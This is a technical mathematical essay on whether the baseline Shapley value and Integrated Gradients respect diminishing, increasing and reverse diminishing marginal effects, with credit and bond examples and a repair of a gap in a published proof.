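The DME axiom does not limit how fast the per-unit attribution falls, so the total attribution can shrink. In the running example with x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 lowers IG's per-unit attribution from 0.25 to 0.0625. The DME axiom allows this, but the total attribution also shrinks, which violates DIM.

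### Diminishing effects and interaction

DME describes how a feature's effect changes as that same feature grows. People easily confuse it with an effect that changes as another feature grows, which is an interaction. Consider

f = x₁² + x₂² − x₁·x₂, with both features between 1 and 2.

The slope in x₁ is 2x₁ − x₂, which is never negative on this range, and the second derivative is 2. So f has IME in x₁ and, by symmetry, in x₂. But the cross derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, is −1, which means that each feature's effect shrinks as the other grows. The increases in the output show both patterns:

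| Context | x₁ from 1 to 1.5 | x₁ from 1.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| x₂ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The numbers grow along each row and shrink down each column, but the IME axiom concerns only the rows. With baseline (1, 1), BShap gives x₁ an attribution of 2 at (2, 1) and 1.5 at (2, 2). The per-unit attribution of x₁ falls only because x₂ changes, so this does not violate the axiom.

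The running example has the opposite combination. It has DME in both features, but its cross derivative, 2x₁·x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)³, is never negative, so increasing one feature raises the other's marginal effect. In some models, a feature's marginal effect diminishes as either feature grows. Chen offers log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂) as an imitation of DME because the impact decreases as x₁ + x₂ grows, which covers both cases.

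Researchers in optimisation have separate terms for these ideas. *Bounding Inefficiency of Equilibria in Continuous Actions Games using Submodularity and Curvature* (2019) calls a smooth function submodular if no cross derivative is positive, and coordinate-wise concave if no second derivative in a single feature is positive. A function is DR-submodular (DR stands for "diminishing returns") exactly when it has both properties. *Continuous Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) proves this equivalence using differences instead of derivatives. Unlike DME, DR-submodularity restricts interactions and does not require the function to be increasing.

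Concavity in each feature also differs from joint concavity, which means concavity along every straight line, including lines on which several features change together. The DME axiom requires only concavity in each feature. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a party whose success depends on the numbers of guests and bottles of wine. Extra guests may add less and less when the wine is fixed, and extra wine may add less and less when the guest list is fixed, but returns need not diminish when every new guest brings a bottle. A simple mathematical example is the product x₁·x₂ with non-negative features. It is linear in each feature, so it has DME in both, but when the two are equal its value is x₁², which accelerates.

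### The property depends on the scale of the output

Any increasing transformation of the output preserves monotonicity but may not preserve DME. Logistic regression, a standard credit-scoring model, is the most important case. It computes a weighted sum of the features, called the log-odds, and converts this into a probability with the function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose an applicant with no late payments has log-odds of −4, and each late payment adds 1.

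| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of default | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of default | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

Every late payment has the same effect on the log-odds. Its effect on the probability grows until the probability reaches one half and then shrinks, so the model has neither DME nor IME over the whole range. Limiting the number of late payments to three would not necessarily give the model either property. The first three late payments have growing effects for this applicant, but shrinking effects for someone whose other features put the starting log-odds at 1.

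A model with DME in log-odds can lose it in the same way. The scores in Chen and Ye's credit model are on the log-odds scale. For example, an applicant with no late payments might have log-odds of −4 from the remaining features.

| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 1 | 2 | Steps in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no payment 30–59 days late | 0.018 | 0.091 | 0.154 | 0.073, 0.063 |
| Probability, one payment 30–59 days late | 0.091 | 0.154 | 0.231 | 0.063, 0.077 |

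The steps shrink in the first row and grow in the second, although in log-odds they shrink in both. So anyone who says that late payments have a diminishing effect on default must specify whether they mean its probability or its log-odds. Related papers differ on this. Chen and Ye tabulate log-odds but identify DME from a plot of probabilities, while *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) calculates attributions for the probability in its logistic examples.

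Whether a marginal effect diminishes also depends on the feature's scale. Changing euros to dollars makes no difference, because it multiplies every distance by the same number, but grouping values into categories of unequal width can. Chen and colleagues replace monthly income with a code from 5 for the poorest group to 0 for the richest. At the low end, one step of the code covers $2,500, but the group from $10,000 to $50,000 is also a single step. An effect that diminishes in dollars may therefore be constant or even increasing in the code.

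### Why anyone wants the axiom

In finance, the way an effect changes is often itself a risk. Chen and Gao begin with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 after assets it held lost value as interest rates rose. A bond's price falls when rates rise, but less steeply at higher rates. Traders call this convexity, and in the terms used here, the price has RDME in the interest rate. Convexity limits the damage from a large rise in rates, so an explanation that did not show it would misrepresent the risk.

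Call and put options, which are the rights to buy and sell a share at a fixed price, are another example. Delta is the first derivative of an option's price with respect to the share price, and Gamma is the second. Gamma is positive for both, while Delta is positive for calls and negative for puts, so calls have IME in the share price and puts have RDME. Banks set limits on their traders' Delta and Gamma, so traders would notice an attribution that contradicted these quantities.

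This knowledge needs checking before anyone uses it as a premise. Chen and Gao also list the second derivative in volatility, called Vomma, as positive for calls and puts, but it is not always positive in the standard Black–Scholes formula. With a zero interest rate and a fixed price equal to the current share price S, a call that runs for time T is worth S·(2Φ(v√T / 2) − 1), where v is the volatility and Φ is the normal distribution function. This value is concave in v, because Φ is concave for positive arguments. When the fixed price is far above the share price and volatility is low, the call's value is convex in v. Option prices therefore rise with volatility but have neither DME nor IME in volatility across all contexts.

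In lending, the axiom is meant to keep explanations consistent with what experts already believe. Chen and colleagues include diminishing marginal effects in the financial knowledge that models should reflect, and cite the US bank regulator's demand for "conceptual soundness". Chen and Guo add that if a method gives the expected results where people know what to expect, they can rely on it more where they do not. This argument is reasonable but limited. A method that fails the axiom gives misleading results for some models with a known shape, but the axiom is only one test of whether a method is reliable.

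### Building models that have the property

Checking a finished model for the property can be hard, because it must hold in every context. The alternative is to build it into the model. Gupta and colleagues start with a model that adds up one curve per feature. Each curve is made of straight pieces between fixed points ν₁ < ν₂ < …, where it takes the values β₁, β₂, …. The curve is increasing if βₖ ≥ βₖ₋₁ for every k, and concave if the slopes (βₖ − βₖ₋₁) / (νₖ − νₖ₋₁) never increase as k grows. These conditions are linear inequalities, so training can enforce them by regularly moving the parameters to the nearest values that satisfy them all.

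Gupta and colleagues allow interactions by feeding the curves into lattices, which are look-up tables that interpolate between their entries. The usual interpolation is linear in each input separately. If the table's values never decrease in an input and the curve for that input is increasing and concave, the result has DME. The designer can choose a different shape for each feature.

A model sometimes has to include interactions between features. Chen and Ye consider a credit model in which a long delay must always add at least as much risk as a short one. If the model only adds up a separate curve for each kind of delay, and the curve for long delays is flat at any point, the curve for short delays can't rise anywhere, and short delays would have no effect. So if the effect of long delays diminishes until it levels off, the designer has to model the two kinds of delay together.

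Neural networks are harder to constrain. Non-negative weights make a ReLU network increasing, but they also make it convex. Gupta and colleagues built networks that could be jointly convex or jointly concave in the chosen features, but not convex in some and concave in others. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a later method by Runje and Shankaranarayana that mixes convex, concave and bounded units, so that an increasing network need not be convex. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses the same kind of network with only convex units to make a function rise with one input, fall with another and be convex in both, which amounts to IME in the first input and RDME in the second.

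To get DME, a designer can train a decreasing convex network on the negative of the target and then reverse the sign of its output. *Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) recommends this method for concavity. *CC-AOS* (2026), which studies when to stop collecting costly data, instead ends its network with a smoothed minimum of straight lines. A minimum of increasing lines is increasing and concave, so the output has DME in the cost of sampling.

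These guarantees may not hold outside the permitted input range or between grid points. Gupta and colleagues replace any value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one, which makes the model flat there. Diminishing returns still hold above the maximum, where the slope falls to zero, but not below the minimum, where the curve is flat before it rises. *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space* (2025) guarantees only at grid points that household consumption is increasing and concave, and warns that interpolation in several dimensions can destroy concavity. This is less of a problem for DME, because interpolation that is linear in each feature separately preserves concavity in each feature.

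Another approach is to penalise violations during training. Chen and Ye enforce monotonicity this way, raising the penalty until they find no violations at the points they check. They acknowledge that this does not certify the model as monotonic. In a one-feature monotonicity test in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), only one of the penalty-like methods avoided violations in every training run. In the paper's convexity tests, a network that was convex by construction never broke the constraint but was less accurate.

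Accuracy is not the main reason to impose these shapes. On 200 test examples of jigsaw-puzzle sales, Gupta and colleagues' lattice model had a squared error of 8,838 with monotonicity alone and 8,315 with all the expected shapes, but an unconstrained neural network had a lower error of 5,652. For wine ratings, adding concavity in price reduced the lattice model's error only from 4.85 to 4.83. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the conference that published the paper, concluded that the real benefit was control over the model and found little evidence for the claim of better interpretability.

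For attribution, control matters most because it guarantees the axiom's premise, but only for the output that the designer constrained. If a credit model is built to have DME in its log-odds but a lender explains the model's probabilities, the premise may be false.

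## The proof for the baseline Shapley value

Chen and Gao state as a theorem that BShap satisfies the DME, RDME and IME axioms. The theorem is true, but their proof contains a step that fails for many models, including the bond formula they use as an example. A complete proof takes four steps and uses only basic calculus.

The proof for DME comes first. It has to show that raising feature i further above its baseline value never raises its per-unit attribution.

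### Reducing the problem to one variable

In game theory, a coalition is a group of players. Here, it is a set S of features, excluding i, that have already switched to their explicand values while the rest keep their baseline values. As in the proof of DIM, z_S is the resulting context.

Hold the baseline and the other features of the explicand fixed, and let u be the value of feature i. For each coalition, define

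g_S(u) = f(u, z_S) − f(x′ᵢ, z_S).

This is the change in output when feature i moves from its baseline value to u in the context z_S. The formula for BShap then becomes

BShapᵢ(u) = Σ w_S · g_S(u),

where w_S is the weight of S in the original formula. These weights are positive, add up to 1 and do not depend on u. BShapᵢ is therefore a weighted average of 2ⁿ⁻¹ functions of one variable.

Each of these functions is zero at the baseline, because g_S(x′ᵢ) subtracts a number from itself. Each also has the same slope as the model in its context, because the subtracted term does not change with u. So if f has DME in feature i, the slope of every g_S is non-increasing.

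In the running example, x₁·x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), with x₂ = 1 and a zero baseline, the first feature can join two coalitions. For the empty coalition, x₂ stays at its baseline of zero, so g(u) = 0. For the coalition {2}, x₂ is 1, so g(u) = u / (u + 1).

### The chord lemma

The next step concerns any function g of one variable with a non-increasing derivative. For any three values a < b < c,

[ g(c) − g(b) ] / (c − b) ≤ [ g(b) − g(a) ] / (b − a).

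In words, the chord over the later interval is no steeper than the chord over the earlier one.

By the mean value theorem, between any two points on a smooth curve there is a point where the curve has the same slope as the chord joining them. For example, a driver who averages 60 km/h on a trip must be going exactly 60 km/h at some moment. The theorem gives a point d between a and b where g′(d) equals the slope of the earlier chord, and a point e between b and c where g′(e) equals the slope of the later one. Since d < b < e and the derivative never increases, g′(e) ≤ g′(d), which proves the lemma.

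For g(u) = u / (u + 1), the chord from 0 to 1 has slope 0.5, and the chord from 1 to 3 has slope (0.75 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.125. The derivative, 1 / (u + 1)², equals these slopes at about u = 0.41 and u = 1.83, one inside each interval.

### From slopes to per-unit attributions

Now let a be the baseline value x′ᵢ, and let b < c be two values of feature i above it. Since g_S(a) = 0, the lemma becomes

[ g_S(c) − g_S(b) ] / (c − b) ≤ g_S(b) / (b − a).

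Multiply both sides by c − b, which is positive, and add g_S(b):

g_S(c) ≤ g_S(b) · [ 1 + (c − b) / (b − a) ] = g_S(b) · (c − a) / (b − a).

Dividing by c − a gives

g_S(c) / (c − a) ≤ g_S(b) / (b − a).

So in each context separately, the change in output per unit of feature i is no larger at c than at b.

### Averaging over the coalitions

Multiply this inequality by w_S for each coalition and add the results:

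BShapᵢ(c) / (c − a) ≤ BShapᵢ(b) / (b − a).

This is the DME axiom, so the proof is complete.

In the running example, the empty coalition contributes nothing. For the coalition {2}, the change per unit is 0.5 at x₁ = 1 and 0.25 at x₁ = 3. Its weight is 1/2, so the per-unit attributions are 0.25 and 0.125. Multiplying each by its x₁ gives the total attributions found earlier, 0.25 and 0.375.

The per-unit attribution can stay the same from b to c only if every g_S is a straight line from a to c, because every weight is positive and a fall in any one context would lower the average. For a model with DME, a constant per-unit attribution therefore means that the feature has a constant effect in every context BShap uses.

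DIM limits how fast the per-unit attribution can fall. Since BShapᵢ(c) is at least BShapᵢ(b), the per-unit attribution at c is at least (b − a) / (c − a) times the one at b. In the running example, tripling x₁ from 1 to 3 lowers the per-unit attribution from 0.25 to 0.125, which is above the lower bound of 0.083.

### Increasing effects and reverse diminishing effects

If f has IME or RDME, the slope of every g_S is non-decreasing. The mean value theorem then gives the chord lemma with ≥ in place of ≤. The other steps only add terms and multiply or divide by positive numbers, so they preserve the reversed inequality. The same proof covers both axioms, even though the output rises under IME and falls under RDME.

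The bond in Chen and Gao's paper has RDME. If the interest rate is r, a bond that pays an amount P in T years is worth f = P·e^(−rT) today. Take a zero baseline for all three features and a bond that pays 100 in ten years. If P is zero the bond is worthless, and if T is zero the interest rate has no effect, so only the coalition {P, T} contributes to the attribution of r. Its weight is 1/3, which gives

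BShap_r = (100/3) · (e^(−10r) − 1).

| Interest rate | Bond price | BShap_r | Per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60.65 | −13.1 | −2.62 |
| 10% | 36.79 | −21.1 | −2.11 |

The total attribution becomes more negative, while the per-unit attribution rises towards zero, as the RDME axiom requires.

### The gap in the published proof

Chen and Gao also use the mean value theorem and then average over coalitions. They first shift the baseline to zero, which affine scale invariance allows. They also assume, without loss of generality, that f is zero at the baseline, because subtracting a constant from a model doesn't change its attributions.

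The trouble comes when they apply the mean value theorem between the baseline value of the feature and b. The slope of that chord is [ f(b, z) − f(0, z) ] / b, but they write f(b, z) / b. Their inequality is therefore

[ f(c, z) − f(b, z) ] / (c − b) ≤ f(b, z) / b.

This would be correct if f(0, z) were zero in every context z. But their assumption makes f zero only where every feature is at its baseline. When the studied feature is at its baseline and the others are not, f can take any value.

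The inequality fails even for a linear model. Let f = x₁ − x₂, which is zero at (0, 0) and has DME in x₁. With x₂ = 5, b = 1 and c = 2, the left side is (−3) − (−4) = 1 and the right side is f(1, 5) = −4, so the inequality would require 1 ≤ −4.

Chen and Gao make the same omission at the end of the proof, where they equate the weighted average of f(b, z_S) / b with the per-unit attribution. In this example, the two contexts are x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 5, so the average is (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5, while the true per-unit attribution is 1. The chain of reasoning becomes 1 ≤ −1.5 = 1, in which both steps are false even though the conclusion, 1 ≤ 1, is true. For f = x₁ + x₂, the inequality happens to hold, since 1 ≤ 6, but the equality still fails because the average is 3.5.

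The bond causes the same problem. It is worth zero when all three features are zero, but a bond that pays 100 in ten years is worth 100 at an interest rate of zero. As the rate rises from 5% to 10%, the bond's price falls by an average of 4.77 per percentage point. The RDME version of the printed inequality requires −4.77 ≥ 60.65 / 5 = 12.13, which is false. With the missing term restored, the right side is (60.65 − 100) / 5 = −7.87, and the inequality holds.

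The error would not have shown up in the running example, because the output there is zero whenever x₁ is zero, so subtracting f(0, z) makes no difference.

The slip may come from the proof of DIM, where Chen subtracts one BShap attribution from another and the terms with the feature at its baseline value cancel. The left side of Chen and Gao's inequality also compares two attributions, so these terms cancel there too. The right side has only one attribution, so its baseline term does not cancel. Chen and Guo keep this term in their later proof for words and other discrete inputs, so that proof has no gap.

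### The repair

The printed proof becomes correct if we apply it to a different model. Define

h(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value).

The subtracted function does not depend on feature i, so by dummy, feature i's attribution under it is zero. By linearity, feature i then has the same attribution under h as under f. The functions h and f also have the same derivatives with respect to xᵢ, so h has DME in feature i whenever f does. Finally, h is zero whenever feature i is at its baseline value, whatever the values of the other features, which is the condition the printed proof requires.

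For f = x₁ − x₂, the new model is h = x₁, and the false inequality 1 ≤ −4 becomes 1 ≤ 1. For the bond, h = P·e^(−rT) − P, which is the change in price due to interest.

The repair preserves only the attribution of feature i. In the linear example, x₂ has an attribution of −5 under f and zero under h. The proof still works because the axiom concerns one feature at a time. To prove the axiom for another feature, we would subtract a different function.

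The functions g_S in the complete proof make the same correction, since g_S(u) is the value of h in the context z_S. Linearity and dummy justify replacing f with h, because any method that satisfies both axioms gives feature i the same attribution under the two models. The DME axiom therefore needs proof only for models that are zero whenever feature i is at its baseline.

### Assumptions the proof does not need

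DME requires that the output never falls as the feature grows, but the proof uses only the fact that the slope never increases. For example, the one-feature model f = 4x − x², with a baseline of zero, has an output that rises until x = 2 and then falls, while its per-unit attribution, 4 − x, falls throughout. The theorem therefore also covers models whose output falls more and more steeply, the case Chen and Gao do not name. A falling per-unit attribution is thus no evidence that the output rises with the feature.

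The proof requires only that f have a first derivative, so that the mean value theorem applies, although Chen and Gao assume that f is analytic. If we define DME by concavity, even the first derivative is unnecessary, because the inequality in the chord lemma is then the definition. The proof therefore covers ReLU networks that have DME in this sense.

The version without derivatives also covers functions that jump at the baseline. Suppose a risk score rises by 10 as soon as a payment is late and then stays constant. The chord from 0 to 1 day has a slope of 10, but the score is flat at every point in between, so the mean value theorem does not apply. The score is still concave over non-negative values, and its per-unit attribution for a payment x days late, 10/x, falls as x increases, as the theorem requires.

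Chen and Gao leave out non-analytic functions, arguing that analytic ones can approximate them as closely as desired. This argument is incomplete because a close approximation to a concave function can still have small ripples that make it non-concave. The direct proof avoids this problem because it doesn't use approximation.

*An explicand above the baseline.* Chen and Gao assume that every feature of the explicand is at or above its baseline value. For features other than i, this is irrelevant, because DME holds in every context. For feature i, the result also holds below the baseline, as long as the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ keeps its minus sign. Here is f = log(1 + x) with a baseline of 3:

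| x | Attribution | Distance from baseline | Per-unit attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | −3 | 0.46 |
| 1 | −0.69 | −2 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 4 | 0.17 |

The per-unit attribution falls as x rises, on both sides of the baseline. For two values u < v below the baseline value a, the slope of the chord from u to a is a weighted average of the slopes from u to v and from v to a. By the chord lemma, the slope from u to v is at least as large as the slope from v to a, so the average is too.

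Chen and Gao's experiment needs this extension. In their main call-option example, the explicand is below the baseline in four of its five features. They then vary the share price from 1,300 to 1,500, a range that includes its baseline value of 1,433.8. They say their assumption loses no generality, presumably because a feature's direction can be reversed. But reversing a feature turns DME into the unnamed case, so the assumption is harmless only because the proof does not depend on the sign of the slope.

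### The attribution is itself concave

The DME axiom compares only chords that start at the baseline. The chord lemma holds for any three values of the feature, so we can average it over the coalitions before setting a to the baseline value. For any a < b < c, this gives

[ BShapᵢ(c) − BShapᵢ(b) ] / (c − b) ≤ [ BShapᵢ(b) − BShapᵢ(a) ] / (b − a).

So when the model is concave in a feature, the feature's BShap attribution is a concave function of the feature's value. If the model has DME, then by DIM the attribution also never falls as that value rises, so it has DME too. In the same way, the attribution has IME when the model has IME, and RDME when the model has RDME.

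In the running example with x₂ = 1, both the per-unit attribution and the successive increases get smaller:

| x₁ | BShap₁ | Per-unit attribution | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.025 |

The axiom alone would not guarantee the last column. Suppose the baseline is zero late payments and a method attributes 1 to one late payment, 1.1 to two and 1.5 to three. The per-unit attributions are 1, 0.55 and 0.5, which the axiom allows. But the second payment adds only 0.1 and the third adds 0.4, so a reader comparing the three explanations would see the effect weaken and then recover. BShap cannot produce this pattern if the model has DME.

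Mathematicians studied the difference between these two conditions long before anyone applied it to attribution. Bruckner and Ostrow (1962), in *Some Function Classes Related to the Class of Convex Functions*, call a function starshaped if f(αx) ≤ αf(x) for every α between 0 and 1. For continuous, non-negative functions that are zero at the origin, this is equivalent to f(x)/x never decreasing, which is what the IME axiom requires of an attribution when the baseline is zero. They prove that every convex function of this kind is starshaped, but some starshaped functions are not convex. For example, x² − x³ is convex only up to x = 1/3 but starshaped up to x = 1/2, because dividing it by x gives x − x², which increases until x = 1/2. Reversing the signs gives the corresponding relationship for concavity and the DME axiom.

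Bruckner and Ostrow also show that a sum of starshaped functions with non-negative weights is starshaped. The final step of the BShap proof works for the same reason. It requires only that, in each context, the change in output per unit from the baseline never increases, which is a weaker condition than concavity. For example, suppose that in every context a model's output is 1, 1.1 and 1.5 above its baseline level when the feature is one, two and three units from the baseline. This model lacks DME, but its BShap per-unit attributions still fall. Unlike concavity, the weaker condition depends on the choice of baseline.

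The per-unit inequality also bounds the attribution for a sum of feature values. Bruckner and Ostrow prove that a starshaped function is superadditive, meaning that f(x + y) ≥ f(x) + f(y). For a model with DME the inequality is reversed, so with a baseline of zero, the attribution for three late payments is at most the sum of the attributions for one and for two. In the running example, BShap₁ is 0.375 at x₁ = 3, while its values at 1 and 2 add up to 0.583.

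## The proof for Integrated Gradients, and why its attributions can still shrink

Chen and Gao also prove the DME, RDME and IME axioms for IG, and this proof has no gap. It is shorter than the proof for BShap because IG averages the model's slope, and the axioms' premises are statements about that slope.

### The proof

Let a be the baseline value of feature i, and let b < c be two values above it. Dividing IGᵢ by the distance xᵢ − a leaves

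IGᵢ / (xᵢ − a) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

So the per-unit attribution is the model's average slope in feature i along the path from baseline to explicand.

Now compare the path to an explicand whose feature i equals b with the path to one whose feature i equals c, all else being equal. At a fraction t of the way, feature i has reached a + t(b − a) on one path and a + t(c − a) on the other. The remaining features have the same values on both paths, because their explicand values have not changed. Call this shared context z_t. The two points differ only in feature i, which is larger on the path to c. If f has DME, its slope in a fixed context never increases with the feature, so

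(∂f/∂xᵢ)(a + t(c − a), z_t) ≤ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(a + t(b − a), z_t) for every t.

Averaging both sides over t gives the DME axiom. Under IME or RDME the slope never decreases, so the same argument with ≥ proves the other two axioms.

In the running example, x₁·x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), the midpoints of the paths to (1, 1) and (3, 1) are (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5). Both have x₂ = 0.5, but the slope in x₁ is lower at the second.

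Chen and Gao justify the inequality between the slopes "by mean-value theorem". The proof for BShap uses this theorem to relate the slope of a chord to the slope of the curve. IG involves no chords, so its proof applies the theorem to the slope instead of the output. Between two input values, the slope changes by their distance times the second derivative at some point in between, so it cannot increase if the second derivative is never positive. The theorem is unnecessary if DME is defined by a non-increasing slope.

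The mistake in the printed BShap proof does not arise for IG. The term missing from that proof does not depend on feature i, so its derivative with respect to that feature is zero and it never enters IG. Chen and Gao also shift the baseline to zero, which is valid because IG satisfies affine scale invariance, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note. The proof above works with any baseline, so it does not need this shift.

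### What the proof needs

As with BShap, the proof does not depend on the sign of the slope, so the result also covers models whose output falls more and more steeply. It also holds when b and c are both below the baseline a, because a + t(c − a) is still larger than a + t(b − a) and the same comparison applies.

The model does not have to be smooth either. If f is concave in feature i, its slope in that feature, where it exists, never increases as the feature increases, so the inequality holds for almost every t whenever IG exists for both explicands. For example, with x₂ = 3 and a zero baseline, min(x₁, x₂) has an average slope in x₁ of 1 when x₁ is below 3 and 0 when x₁ is above 3. The per-unit attribution falls when x₁ passes 3, as the DME axiom requires.

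This direct argument is better than approximating a ReLU network with a smooth model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider replacing each ReLU unit with a softplus, the smooth curve ln(1 + e^(αz)) / α, which approaches max(0, z) as α grows. They prove that the IG attributions converge to those of the original network, provided that almost all of the path avoids the kinks. But the smooth version may lack DME even when the original network has it. The network x + max(0, 2x) − 2·max(0, x) always outputs x, so it has DME, but its softplus version is convex near zero for every α, so it does not.

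IG requires gradients, so the proof does not cover tree models. Chen and Guo chose not to use IG for text, partly because words have no derivatives.

The proof requires DME only in the contexts z_t, in which all the other features have covered the same fraction of their distance. BShap uses contexts in which each of the other features is at one end or the other. With two features, BShap therefore sees only the ends of the line that IG averages over, which can make a large difference. Take

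f = 4x₁²·x₂(1 − x₂), with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ between 0 and 1,

and explain (x₁, 1) from a zero baseline. The model has IME in x₁. Its output is zero at both x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so BShap₁ is zero. IG passes through the contexts in between and gives

IG₁ = x₁ ∫₀¹ 8(t·x₁)·t(1 − t) dt = (2/3)·x₁².

Both methods satisfy the IME axiom, since BShap's attribution per unit is always zero and so never falls, while IG's is (2/3)·x₁, which rises. But only IG shows that x₁ has an effect and that the effect increases. With three or more features, BShap can also show an effect that IG misses, because it then uses contexts that are not on IG's path.

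### Why the attribution can still shrink

An IG attribution is the distance from the baseline times the average slope along the path, and the DME axiom does not limit how far that slope can fall. If the distance doubles and the average slope falls by more than half, the attribution shrinks, which violates DIM.

In the running example with x₂ = 1, the average slope is 1 / (1 + x₁)². In the next table, x₁ doubles with each row.

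| x₁ | Average slope | As a share of the previous slope | IG₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.444 | – | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 56% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 44% | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 36% | 0.160 |

The attribution grows while the slope keeps more than half of its previous value, and shrinks afterwards.

For a model with DME, tripling the feature's distance from the baseline multiplies a positive BShap attribution by at most 3, and by at least 1 because BShap also satisfies DIM. IG has the same upper limit, but its only lower limit comes from AIM, which keeps the attribution from falling below zero. For the minimum function, the IG attribution of x₁ drops to zero when x₁ passes x₂.

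Chen and colleagues propose a version of DIM for groups of features. If the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature should not lower the total attribution of its group. IG fails this too, since a group can consist of a single feature. But when the group contains every feature, completeness makes its attribution equal to the whole change in output, which cannot fall. In the running example, IG₁ shrinks when x₁ rises from 1 to 4, while IG₁ + IG₂ grows from 0.5 to 0.8. Adding up the attributions of strongly interacting features can therefore hide a shift of credit between them.

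### Increasing effects prevent the shrinkage

Chen and Gao prove that IG satisfies DIM for any feature in which the model has IME. Write S(b) and S(c) for the average slopes on the paths to b and c. The change in the attribution is

(c − a)·S(c) − (b − a)·S(b) = (c − b)·S(c) + (b − a)·[ S(c) − S(b) ].

The term (c − b)·S(c) is non-negative because the model's output never decreases as the feature increases. The remaining term is also non-negative because IME makes S(c) at least as large as S(b). So the attribution never decreases. Chen and Gao's version drops (c − b)·S(c) at the start and shows that the rest is non-negative.

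Products of powers, such as f = x₁²·x₂, illustrate the theorem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, with a zero baseline, IG divides the output of such a product among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. IG therefore gives x₁ two-thirds of the output of f, whereas BShap gives it half. With x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 to 3 raises IG₁ from 0.67 to 2.67 to 6, and IG₁ per unit of x₁ from 0.67 to 1.33 to 2.

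The theorem does not hold below the baseline, so Chen and Gao's assumption that the explicand is at or above it, which was harmless for the DME and IME axioms, matters here. Measure the first feature of the running example downwards from 3, so that y = 3 − x₁, and reverse the sign of the output:

f = −(3 − y)·x₂ / (3 − y + x₂), with y between 0 and 3.

This model rises with y at an increasing rate, so it has IME. Let the baseline be y = 3 and x₂ = 0, and let the explicand have x₂ = 1. IG attributes −0.1875 to y when the explicand has y = 0 and −0.25 when it has y = 2, so raising y lowers its attribution.

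Below the baseline, DME guarantees DIM. As the feature rises towards the baseline, its distance from the baseline shrinks and the average slope does not grow, so the negative attribution moves towards zero.

Chen and Gao infer that IG can satisfy DIM for call options because these options have IME in the share price. The inference is sound only when the share price is above its baseline value. In their main example of a call, the price is below its baseline, so the theorem doesn't guarantee DIM there.

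### A weaker condition

IME is a stronger condition than DIM requires. Diminishing effects violate DIM only when the slope falls too quickly, so there should be a condition that limits how quickly it may fall. Chen and Gao do not give this condition, but it can be derived by differentiating the attribution.

Suppose the model has second derivatives in feature i, and let xᵢ rise a little. The factor xᵢ − a grows, and each point on the path moves as well. The point at fraction t moves t times as far as the explicand does. By the product and chain rules,

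dIGᵢ/dxᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ + t(xᵢ − a)·∂²f/∂xᵢ² ] dt,

with both derivatives taken at the path point x′ + t(x − x′). The factor t(xᵢ − a) is the distance that feature i has covered at that point. Call it d. For an increasing model and a value above the baseline, the expression in brackets can be negative only where the second derivative is negative. It is not negative there either if

d · |∂²f/∂xᵢ²| ≤ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

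If this inequality holds at every point on the path where the second derivative is negative, the attribution's rate of change is zero or positive, so DIM holds locally. To guarantee that the attribution doesn't fall between two values b and c, the inequality must hold on the path to every value in between.

The inequality holds exactly when d times the slope never decreases as the feature grows. If the distance doubles, for example, the slope can fall to half its value but no lower. When f is the utility of wealth and the baseline is zero, economists call the ratio of d·|∂²f/∂xᵢ²| to ∂f/∂xᵢ relative risk aversion, and the inequality requires it to be at most 1.

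The function log(1 + x) with a zero baseline satisfies the condition everywhere. Its slope is 1 / (1 + x) and its second derivative is −1 / (1 + x)², so the inequality becomes x / (1 + x)² ≤ 1 / (1 + x), or x ≤ 1 + x. Completeness already guarantees this for a single feature, because it gives that feature the whole increase in output. The condition becomes useful when features interact. For log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), the inequality for x₁ reduces to 10x₁ ≤ 1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂, which always holds for non-negative features. IG therefore satisfies DIM for this model even though the model's effects diminish. With x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 increases IG₁ from 1.58 to 2.84.

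The running example passes only up to a point. Its slope in x₁ is x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)² and its second derivative is −2x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)³. At a point on the path, where the features are t·x₁ and t·x₂ and d = t·x₁, the inequality simplifies to

2x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1,

which means x₁ ≤ x₂. The fraction t has cancelled, so the whole path passes or the whole path fails. This is why the condition identifies the exact place at which IG₁ starts to shrink.

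In general the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because positive values of the expression at some points on the path can outweigh negative values at others. For the one-feature model 1 − e⁻ˣ with a zero baseline, the inequality holds only up to x = 1, but the attribution equals the output and keeps rising beyond that point.

### The attribution need not bend the way the model does

When a model is concave or convex in a feature, so is the feature's BShap attribution. For IG, the axioms hold for the per-unit attribution, but the attribution itself can have the opposite curvature.

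With x₂ = 1, the running example's attribution IG₁ = x₁ / (1 + x₁)² is concave only until x₁ = 2. It changes by −0.035 as x₁ goes from 2 to 3 and by −0.028 from 3 to 4, but a concave function's changes over successive equal steps cannot increase.

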